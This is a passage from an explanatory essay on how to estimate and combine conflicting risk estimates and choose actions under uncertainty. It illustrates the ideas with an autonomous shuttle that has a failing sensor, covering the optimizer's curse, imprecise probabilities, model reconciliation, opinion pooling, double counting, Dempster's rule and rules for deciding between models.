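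Some people would still choose K for a single use, because they value known risks for their own sake. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the best-known evidence, a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies that blue is more likely than red, since both of its bets include yellow.

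One explanation is that people are right to distinguish a known chance of 1 in 3 from an unknown one. Another, from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people suspect a trick, because in real life someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may know more about them than you do. It seems sensible to have the same suspicion about a new product whose maker says it probably has no defect. But a buyer who suspects the maker should raise their estimate of the probability of a defect above 50%, and then U is riskier than K.

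If the probabilities are equal, choosing K for a single use adds no risk. If K's risk rises to 1.1%, somebody who still chooses K accepts an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of injury in exchange for knowing the odds. People may make that trade for themselves, but it is harder to justify making it for a shuttle's passengers, whose main concern is presumably to avoid injury.

### When the analysis may be wrong

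So far, the uncertainty has been about a defect that somebody thought of. The analysis itself can also contain an unnoticed mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability *if the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe. Its overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

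where the vertical bar means "if the argument is".

Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the catastrophe is unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same reasoning can justify the lifeboats on Hansson's ship. If they would cost $1 billion per life saved at the calculated risk, but the real risk is a thousand times higher, they cost $1 million per life saved, which many governments would pay.

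A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. A paper can also be wrong without being retracted. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though mostly from rounding and copying. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite strong reasons to be careful.

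Ord and colleagues suggest estimating three kinds of failure separately. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the arithmetic may be wrong. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, and the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

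If we invent values of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.995, their product is about 0.985, which leaves about a 1.5% chance of a flaw. Most of that chance comes from the model, so a reviewer should spend the most time there.

A mistake could just as well have made an estimate of 40% too high as too low. But if the stated probability is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it and a great deal above it, so nearly any correction will be upward. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9999%.

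Another objection is that the doubt never ends, because an analysis of the flaws could itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can make the doubt much smaller. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the probability of catastrophe in the example falls to about two in a billion. As with the three safety valves, this calculation doesn't hold if the arguments share a source of error, such as the same faulty measurements.

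Confidence in an argument falls with each additional part that must hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case meant to show that an AI model can't give serious help to people planning cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, one must be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. They think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially where a component is a judgement about the future, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. A developer can also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of large losses, and be more confident in it.

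Doubt about the analysis matters most for very low estimates. It can also matter for the shuttle, whose failing sensor makes a flaw in the analysis more likely. Suppose there is a 4% chance that model A is badly wrong, in which case every action has a risk of 500 in 100,000. The risk per 100,000 then rises from 10 to about 30 for pulling over, from 25 to 44 for continuing slowly, and from 50 to 68 for stopping. The order stays the same, but stopping is now about twice as risky as pulling over, down from five times. An absolute limit of 20 in 100,000 would now rule out all three actions.

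The order can change if the flaw is worse for one action than for the others. For example, if the faulty sensor is the one that detects people at the roadside, pulling over might have a risk of 1,000 when the model is wrong. Its overall risk would then be about 50, and continuing slowly, at 44, would be the safest action. A designer therefore needs to consider what each action would lead to if the model is wrong, as well as how likely the model is to be wrong.

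A ranking of dangers can also reflect how well people understand each one, as well as how dangerous it is. In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel suggests that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. Someone might start by giving each threat a 10% chance of being disastrous by default. Research will probably show that most of the threats that can be studied well, such as climate change, with its models and historical records, would not be disastrous. It can't show this for the others, which he thinks include AI that pursues the wrong goals. He thinks it is reasonable to worry most about the threats that remain, even if most of them would also turn out to be minor.

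### Why the option that looks safest is often riskier than it looks

Even if every risk estimate is sound and unbiased, the lowest one is likely to be too low. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect the *optimizer's curse* and showed that it affects anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the best.

Suppose a planner compares three actions, each with a true risk of 50. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the estimates are within 10 of the true risk. The planner chooses the action with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 41.5, but the action's true risk is still 50.

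Choosing the action with the lowest estimate introduces a bias even though each individual estimate is unbiased, because an action is more likely to have the lowest estimate if its error happens to be downward. The bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, quotes a standard AI textbook's figures of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. It discusses values, where the highest estimate is too high, but the mathematics is the same for risks. With thirty actions, the lowest estimate in the example would average about 30.

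This is a serious problem for shields. Suppose an absolute limit permits only actions with a risk below 45, so none of these actions should pass. Each action still has a 31% chance of getting an estimate below 45. The chance that at least one passes is 67% with three actions and almost 100% with thirty. So a planner that generates many trajectories and checks each against a limit will regularly find one that passes only because of an estimation error. Errors also distort relative limits. A limit of twice the lowest risk should be 100 here, but with three actions it averages about 83.

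The curse is weaker when the true risks are far apart, since the best action then tends to win whatever the errors are. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their own article, after finding a mistake in the simulation behind some of its figures. (The conclusion survived, but it is a neat example of a flaw in a careful analysis.)

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a *prior*, which is what one would expect the risk to be before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then

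adjusted risk = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error spread)²)

where each spread is a standard deviation. A precise estimate has a w near 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the prior average.

Suppose actions of a certain kind have an average risk of 50, with a spread of 10. One action has an estimate of 40 and an error spread of 20, so w = 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 and the adjusted risk is (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 50) = 48. A second action has an estimate of 45 and an error spread of 5, so w = 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 and the adjusted risk is (0.8 × 45) + (0.2 × 50) = 46. The second action is the better choice, even though its original estimate was higher.

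If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean leaves their order unchanged. The planner would choose the same action as before, but with a more realistic figure for its risk, which it needs to check whether the action is within an absolute limit.

The hard part is finding the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that a wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. A *hierarchical* analysis estimates the prior from the whole group of options instead of fixing it in advance. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper on decision trees published a year later, which a co-author recalls in the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). The method should work well for a planner that has scored thousands of similar trajectories. Three estimates give very little information about the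 group they come from, so the shuttle's prior would have to come from records of other breakdowns.

It also makes sense to get a second, independent estimate of the risk of the action that looks safest. This estimate doesn't tend to be too low, because it wasn't used to choose the action.

### Sets of probabilities

All these corrections need further probabilities: that a product has a defect, that an argument is flawed, or that a risk lies near the prior average. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any particular figure. In the example of option U, we assumed the two possibilities were equally likely, but real engineers might know only that the defect could be there.

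Someone with no reason to favour either outcome could assume a probability of 50%, but this treats not knowing the probability as if it were the same as knowing that a coin is fair. The article on imprecise probabilities uses the example of estimating how likely it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. The evidence seems to give no reason to choose 0.75 over 0.7497.

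The alternative is a *set of probabilities*, which contains every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee. Each member has a definite probability for everything, and the committee as a whole represents what the evidence supports. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give an event are its *lower* and *upper* probabilities. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

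A set holds more information than these ranges. Blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every member of the set. Such links can settle which action is safer. Suppose a road may be icy, and a shuttle's risk is between 1 and 10 at a low speed and between 3 and 30 at a higher one. The ranges overlap, so they don't show which speed is safer. But if the higher speed triples the risk in every member, whether or not the road is icy, then the lower speed is safer in every member.

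An action is clearly the safest if it has the lowest risk under every assignment in the set, but often no action does. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 10% to 90% that U has the defect. U's risk per use is then between 0.2% and 1.8%, while K's is 1%, so K is safer under some assignments and U is safer under others.

This is different from a tie. If two options had exactly the same risk, the slightest improvement to one would make it the safer option. Reducing U's risk by a hundredth of a percentage point doesn't make U the safer option, because the members who preferred K by a wide margin still prefer it. The evidence doesn't support calling the two equally safe or choosing one over the other.

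New evidence can resolve the disagreement. Each member updates their probabilities in the usual way, and the updated probabilities form the new set. If the operator uses U repeatedly without an injury, every member's probability for the defect falls. After 109 such uses, even the member who started at 90% puts it just below 50%, and the whole committee agrees that U is safer than K for the next use.

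Estimates from a wider set of probabilities change more slowly with new evidence. If the set included a probability of 1 that the defect exists, no number of uses without injury would lower it, and the upper risk would stay at 2% until the shuttle went out of service. So someone still has to decide which probabilities are too extreme to include, though this is less demanding than choosing a single figure.

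Models A and B give the shuttle a set with two members:

| Action | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50 | 50 |
| Pull over | 10 | 100 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25 | 60 |

No action has the lowest risk under both models, so the shuttle has no clearly safest action unless someone can justify merging the estimates into one. Without that justification, it needs a rule for choosing an action while the estimates conflict.

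## Can conflicting risk estimates be turned into one?

Whether there is a sensible way to merge the estimates from models A and B depends on why the models disagree.

### Why competent estimates differ

Some risk estimates seem to conflict only because they use different units or count different things. If one engineer gives the risk of a bus route as 1 injury per million miles and another gives it as 20 per million hours, they agree, provided the bus averages 20 miles an hour. One analyst may count only the injuries that happen while a vehicle is pulling over, while another also counts those that happen during the half hour its passengers then spend at the roadside. One may count bruises, and another only broken bones. It makes sense to check for these differences first, because the check is easy and averaging estimates that differ in these ways gives a meaningless result.

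The shuttle's models answer the same question, so their conflict has some other cause. They may have learned from different data, such as city streets and motorways, or one of them may contain a mistake. They may also use different *reference classes*, the groups of past cases that an estimate draws on. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses the example of the probability that a woman will die within 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate for women of her age, or for women of her age with high blood pressure, and could also add her weight, job and vaccination history. Each group gives a different figure. The insurer can't use everything it knows about her, because the group would then be too small to learn from.

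Models with the same data and overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that it occurs in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. A bank's model may therefore reject a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved.

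### Letting outcomes decide

If two models disagree about many cases, records of what happened can show where at least one of them is wrong. Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile:

1. Collect the cases in which the two estimates differ by more than a chosen margin, ε.
2. Separate the cases in which one model's estimate is higher from those in which the other's is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average estimate with how often the event actually happened.
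4. Find the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's estimates for that group by the size of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε in less than a chosen share of cases, α.

Suppose models P and Q estimate how likely a breakdown is to cause emergency braking. In 2,000 of 10,000 recorded breakdowns, they differ by more than 5 percentage points:

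| Group | Cases | P's average | Q's average | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is higher | 1,200 | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Q is higher | 800 | 15% | 25% | 20% |

P's 18-point error in the 1,200 cases is the largest, so Reconcile subtracts 18 points from each of P's estimates there. This lowers P's average for those cases to 12%, close to Q's.

There is always something to correct while the disagreement is large. If P is more than ε above Q in every case in a group, their averages also differ by more than ε, and the actual frequency can't be close to both. Each correction also makes the model more accurate. Roth and colleagues measure accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A correction lowers it by

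(group's share of all cases) × (average error)² = 0.12 × 0.18² ≈ 0.004

A Brier score can't go below zero, so the corrections must come to an end. Roth and colleagues prove that this takes at most

16 × (sum of the two Brier scores) ÷ (α × ε²)

rounds. By then the models differ by more than ε in less than a share α of cases, and neither is less accurate than it was. With enough data, much the same holds for new cases. The number of records required grows roughly as 1 ÷ (α³ε²), however complicated the models are, but the records must be fresh ones that neither model learned from.

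In practice, Reconcile is much faster than the formula suggests. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, reoffending and credit risk. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points in at least 5% of cases. Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical maximum was never below 344, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero.

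To merge more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile two, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third, and so on. The order matters a little. On one dataset, two different orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. But the method copes well with bad models. When the researchers replaced models with random guessers, two or three guessers were enough to spoil a majority vote, while the chain of reconciliations held up until no real model was left. (On some tasks, plain averaging was still more accurate.)

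Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee only that forecasts will agree, not that the forecasts will be true. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A record of past rain can't show whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the wet days were fixed long in advance. Forecasters who all say 50% already agree, so they have nothing to reconcile, even if a better forecaster could name every wet day ahead of time.

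Haghighat and colleagues reconciled 25 models, pair by pair, on four datasets and found that agreement improved much more than accuracy. The share of cases in which two models differed by more than 5 points fell by between 91% and almost 100%, but the average gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar cases shrank by only 1–5%. The models shared some mistakes, which therefore caused no disagreement. Also correcting each model against the outcomes of similar cases shrank the gap by 6–14%, though the models then classified slightly fewer cases correctly.

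Another of their techniques looks risky for safety work. It treats an outcome as an outlier, and changes the record, if the models on average confidently predicted the opposite. That can be reasonable when records contain typing errors. But if the models give every breakdown a very low risk, each real injury looks like an outlier, and changing the record would erase the evidence that the models are wrong.

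Roth and colleagues suggest spending more time and expertise on the cases that remain in dispute, which is practical because they are rare. However, α limits only the number of disputed cases, not how much is at stake in them. Two driving models could agree on 99% of journeys and still disagree about every journey with a failing sensor.

### Agreeing on what to do

Models can agree on every probability and still lead to worse decisions than before. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with a simple example. A hospital treats anyone whose estimated probability of illness is above 50%. Half of its patients are of a type that never has the disease, and the other half always have it. With one choice of numbers, the estimates are:

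| | Never ill | Always ill |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40% | 20% |
| Model Q | 60% | 40% |

With P, the hospital treats nobody, which is right for half the patients. With Q, it treats exactly the wrong half. But Q's average of 50% matches the true rate of illness, while P's average of 30% is too low. Reconcile therefore adds 20 points to P's estimates, which makes P identical to Q. P's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36, but a hospital using the adjusted estimates makes the wrong decision about every patient.

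Du and colleagues' procedure, ReDCal, looks for cases in which the two models recommend different actions and at least one model estimates that the harm from those actions differs by more than a set margin. It corrects the model whose estimate of that difference is less accurate. It then groups cases by the action the corrected model recommends and adjusts the model's estimates in each group until they match the outcomes on average. The models end up recommending the same action in almost all cases. Their accuracy improves, and the harm from their decisions can increase by no more than a small amount that the user sets.

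In tests on photographs of everyday objects and of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced losses from wrong decisions more than Reconcile did, but improved Brier scores less. That trade-off seems good for a vehicle, which has to choose an action and not just report a number. Risk estimates of 19 and 21 in 100,000 are almost equal, but a shield with an absolute limit of 20 would permit an action at 19 and block it at 21.

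### When harm is rare

These methods work best for events that happen often. Behzad and colleagues counted two estimates as conflicting only if they differed by more than 0.2. The shuttle's estimates for pulling over, 0.0001 and 0.001, differ by 0.0009, so Reconcile would not change them with that margin. With a margin of 0.0005 and an α of 5%, the formula gives about 30 billion records as the number needed in the worst case. Comparing the two models directly takes far fewer records, but still many.

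Suppose the operator trusts the models equally and then records 1,000 cases in which a shuttle with this fault pulled over and nobody was hurt. The probability of such a record is 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905 if model A is right, and 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368 if model B is right. The probability that A is the right one rises from 50% to only

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.368) ≈ 71%

It would take about 3,270 harmless cases to reach 95%. A single injury among the first 1,000 would instead cut it to about 20%.

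Counting near misses could speed this up. If both models imply that near misses are 100 times as common as injuries, one model predicts a near miss in 1% of cases and the other in 10%, and 31 cases without a near miss would be enough to reach 95%. This depends on the factor of 100, and a model could be right about how often near misses happen but wrong about how many of them lead to injuries.

### Averaging

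A shuttle with a failing sensor can combine its conflicting risk estimates with a formula, without waiting for thousands of cases. Statisticians call this *pooling*. Dietrich and List (2014) compare the main formulas in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. *Linear pooling* takes the arithmetic mean of the estimates, with or without weights. *Geometric pooling* takes the geometric mean (for two estimates, the square root of their product) and rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

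The two can differ enormously when harm is rare. For estimates of one in a million and one in a hundred,

arithmetic mean = (0.000001 + 0.01) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

geometric mean = √(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Rescaling hardly changes the second figure. The arithmetic mean, 0.5%, is the probability of harm if one of the two estimates is right and each is equally likely to be. To justify the geometric mean, 0.01%, one would have to be about 99% sure that the lower estimate is right. Geometric pooling therefore seems much too optimistic when the estimates come from rival theories. It makes more sense when they are different readings of the same evidence, because it amounts to averaging the strength of the evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* explains. The same paper reports that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which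 tend to overfit past data.

For the shuttle, the choice of formula changes the safest action:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pull over | 10 | 100 | 55 | 32 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25 | 60 | 42.5 | 39 |

Continuing is safest by the arithmetic mean, although neither model ranks it first, and pulling over is safest by the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean seems better here because the models are competing, but its result depends on their weights. Continuing is safest if model A's weight is between about 29% and 73%, stopping is safest below that range, and pulling over is safest above it. The 1,000 harmless cases raised A's weight to 71%, which is just too low to change the choice.

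Each formula also has a useful property that the other lacks. Geometric pooling gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose two experts put the probability of a brake fault at 1% and 50%, and then a warning light comes on, which is ten times as likely to happen with a fault as without one. Updating each estimate and then averaging gives 50%, while averaging first and then updating gives 77%. Geometric pooling gives 50% in either order.

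Geometric pooling, however, depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist and a 40% chance of hitting a car, and another gives 40% and 10%. Both give a 50% chance of a collision, and pooling that figure gives 50%. But treating the two kinds of collision as separate outcomes gives 22% each, or 44% in total. Linear pooling gives 50% either way, but with geometric pooling a programmer could lower the calculated risk just by splitting one outcome into two.

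*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula can have both properties unless it follows one expert and ignores the rest. Some statisticians reply that a pooled opinion belongs to nobody, so it need not behave like one person's beliefs. That reply is less reassuring when a vehicle has to act on the pooled figure as if it were a belief.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) includes another complaint in its survey of the arguments, that linear pooling can link events that every expert considers independent. Suppose one expert thinks each of two brakes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, another thinks the chance is 1 in 10, and both think the brakes fail independently. Averaging their estimates gives each brake about a 5% chance of failing and a 0.5% chance that both fail, twice what independence would imply. Dietrich and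 List doubt that pooling must always preserve independence, and the link seems right in this case. If one brake fails, the pessimistic expert is probably more accurate, so the other brake is more likely to fail too.

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Averaging of any kind goes wrong when the sources have different evidence. Suppose 1% of the people standing beside a road are about to step into it. For one person, a camera reading of their posture raises the probability to 10%, and an independent radar reading of their movement would also raise it to 10% by itself. The average is 10%, but the two readings together should raise the probability above 10%.

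The calculation is easiest with *odds*, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each reading raises the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, which multiplies them by 11. Together, the readings multiply them by 121:

121 × 1/99 ≈ 1.22, or a probability of 55%

Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling* for cases like this. It breaks a rule that sounds obvious, that if all the sources give the same probability, the pooled probability should be the same too. But the rule makes sense only if the sources have nothing to add to one another. With two sources, the formula is

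combined odds = (odds from one source × odds from the other) ÷ (odds from what they share)

Here the sources share only the knowledge that 1% of people step out. A programmer can easily forget to divide by the odds for that shared 1%. Multiplying the odds from the two readings without dividing gives 1.2%, which is lower than either reading alone. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) observes that this bare product belongs to the same family of rules but assumes a uniform starting point, which here means 50% instead of 1%.

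The formula also shows how much depends on overlap. Suppose the camera and the radar both use the same map, which marks a bus stop nearby:

| Probability that the shared evidence supports | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% (nothing shared except the general rate) | 55% |
| 5% (some evidence shared) | 19% |
| 10% (all evidence shared) | 10% |

In every row, each source reports 10%. The system can't tell from the reports which row applies, so its designer has to keep track of where the evidence came from.

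Treating shared evidence as independent is called *double counting*, and it is especially dangerous when the evidence is reassuring. Suppose five programs analyse the same camera image, which lowers the probability that someone is about to step out from 1% to 0.1%. If the vehicle treats their results as independent, it calculates a probability of about 1 in 10 million. But the results are not independent, because a smear on the lens would affect all five. Messages between vehicles can also cause double counting. If one vehicle reports a clear road and another passes the report on, the first may receive its own observation back and treat it as confirmation.

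Exchanging estimates can also fail to combine the evidence. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions must agree if they have common knowledge of each other's estimates (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) develops agreement methods that real computers can carry out. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends this to parties that learn only from their own data and exchange only predictions. This approach might suit companies that won't share crash records.

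But people can agree on a risk estimate before they have pooled what they know. Suppose a tank will leak if exactly one of its two valves is open. Each valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and each of two inspectors has seen a different valve. Both put the probability of a leak at 50%, so they agree from the start, although together they could work out for certain whether the tank will leak. To do that, they need to share what they saw as well as their estimates.

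### Whose estimate should count for more?

A designer can give more weight to better sources, judging them by their past accuracy. For rare harms, though, a record takes a long time to build, as in the example of the 1,000 harmless cases. If a designer picks the model with the best record out of many, that record is also partly luck, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

Dietrich and List point out that linear pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% if a model gets more weight on the outcomes it predicts best. Suppose model P is better at predicting collisions with pedestrians and gives a 50% chance of hitting one. Model Q is better at predicting collisions with cars and gives a 50% chance of hitting one. Both give a 50% chance of hitting nothing. Using P's estimate for pedestrians and Q's for cars gives 50% for each collision and 50% for no collision, or 150%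 in total.

A source's other answers can show whether to trust it. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon probably is an extraterrestrial, the man should also ignore that professor's view of the residence. Averaging only the answers about the residence leaves out this information. If a vehicle's perception program reports a pedestrian twelve metres tall, that is a reason for the vehicle to rely less on the program's other reports.

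*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vehicles weigh each other's reports by quality instead of following the majority. In its example, each of four vehicles at a junction may or may not have detected a pedestrian. One is closest and has the best viewing angle, so it outranks the rest, and another is worst on both counts. The other two can't be ranked against each other, because one has the better angle and the other is closer. Under one proposed rule, a vehicle changes its belief only if every higher-ranking vehicle it consults disagrees with it.

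Whether vehicles should vote or follow the best one depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose three vehicles make independent errors. If one is right 99% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 84% of the time, so all three should follow the best vehicle. But if each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, so voting is better. Saidi and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of collaboration depends heavily on the quality of the group.

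The ranking relies on measurable advantages such as distance and angle, which don't guarantee a correct report. The closest vehicle may have a dirty camera, for example. Reports are also limited to true or false, with no measure of confidence, so a low-confidence report counts as much as a certain one. And once lower-ranking vehicles adopt the top-ranked vehicle's report and pass it on, four identical reports may come from a single observation. A vehicle that later treats them as independent would count that observation four times.

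### When sources flatly contradict each other

Engineers sometimes combine sensor readings using *Dempster's rule*, from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory allows a source to leave part of its belief undecided. For example, a camera reading might put 70% on "pedestrian" and 30% on "pedestrian or signpost", without dividing the 30% between the two. The rule multiplies each share from one source by each share from the other and assigns each product to the possibilities that both shares include. It discards the products of pairs with no possibility in common and scales up the rest to total 100%.

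In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis (99%) or a brain tumour (1%), and another thinks it is concussion (99%) or a brain tumour (1%). The diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, and multiplying the two probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% and assigns the tumour a probability of 100%, though both doctors considered it very unlikely. An autonomous vehicle that uses the rule could make the same mistake. If its camera indicates a shadow (99%) or a plastic bag (1%), and its laser scanner indicates a pedestrian (99%) or a plastic bag (1%), the rule identifies the object as a plastic bag, and the vehicle may drive on.

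The doctors' estimates are partly to blame for this result. One doctor has completely ruled out concussion and the other has completely ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. Very few doctors should be that sure. If each gives the other's diagnosis a 1% chance and lowers their own to 98%, the rule gives meningitis and concussion almost 50% each and the tumour about 0.5%. Designers should therefore be very reluctant to let any source assign a probability of zero. The share of probability that the rule discards as contradictory is also a useful warning. When it reaches 99.99%, a source has probably failed, and the system should look for the fault before merging anything.

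### What a single figure is good for

A merged figure can be reliable for one purpose and misleading for another. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) proposes that statisticians state which predictions a probability is good for. Suppose a sensor misses 10% of pedestrians overall, it rains half the time, and nobody knows whether rain affects the sensor. Using 10% in all weather correctly predicts the average number of misses, whatever the effect of rain, but it may be wrong for rainy weather alone.

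Suppose a miss does five times as much harm in rain, because the vehicle takes longer to stop. If a miss in dry weather counts as 1 unit of harm, applying the 10% figure to both kinds of weather gives an average harm of 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.3 per pedestrian. But the true average is 0.5 if all the misses happen in rain and 0.1 if they all happen in dry weather, so the 10% figure doesn't reliably predict harm, even though it predicts misses well.

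### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that conflicting estimates still matter when they all favour the same action. He challenges the principle in welfare economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He argues that unanimity doesn't justify this conclusion when people have different reasons for their preference, and calls such unanimity *spurious*. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor argument for war.

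The same thing can happen with risk. Suppose a mechanic and a driver both advise a shuttle to continue instead of pulling over. The mechanic thinks that the road is probably icy and that continuing is safer on ice. The driver thinks that the road is probably dry and that continuing is safer when it is dry. The risks are per 100,000:

| | Mechanic | Driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ice | 90% | 10% | 50% |
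| Risk of continuing on ice | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Risk of continuing on a dry road | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Risk of pulling over on ice | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Risk of pulling over on a dry road | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Overall risk of continuing** | **13** | **13** | **25** |
| **Overall risk of pulling over** | **28** | **28** | **20** |

They agree on the action and even on the overall risks. But if somebody averages their reasons and then calculates the risks, pulling over is safer.

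Their advice would be sound if either were right about everything, but each could be right about something different. If the mechanic is right about the ice and the driver is right about what ice does, continuing has a risk of 37 and pulling over has a risk of 12.

Advisers can agree for different reasons without weakening their agreement, as long as the reasons can all be true. If the mechanic had recommended continuing because of the brakes and the driver because of the traffic, both could be right, and two independent reasons would be better than one. A system that records only each adviser's recommendation or overall risk estimate can't detect when the reasons conflict, so it should also record the assumptions behind them. In the actual case, a road thermometer would reveal the conflict, because whether it showed ice or a dry road, the mechanic and the driver would no longer recommend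 the same action.

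## How should a system choose while the estimates still conflict?

A shuttle with a failing sensor may have no road thermometer and no time to collect records. Models A and B disagree about which action is safest, and nobody can justify a weight for either, but the shuttle still has to act. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an action directly from the conflicting estimates.

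### Three rules and two answers

*Equal weighting* averages the estimates, as if each model had a 50% chance of being right. The *worst-case rule* chooses the action whose highest risk estimate is lowest.

Another rule chooses the action whose greatest *regret* under any of the models is smallest. Regret is how much riskier an action is than the best available one if a given model is right. If model A is right, the best action is pulling over (10), so stopping (50) has a regret of 40. If model B is right, stopping is the best action, so its regret is 0.

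| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Highest estimate | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 40 |
| Pull over | 10 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25 | 60 | **42.5** | 60 | **15** |

Equal weighting and regret favour continuing, while the worst-case rule favours stopping. Stopping the shuttle leads to 25 more injuries per 100,000 than continuing if model A is right, and 10 fewer if model B is right. The worst-case rule does not count the 25 because it compares only the highest estimate for each option, 50 for stopping and 60 for continuing. Stopping lowers expected harm only if model B has more than a 71% chance of being right.

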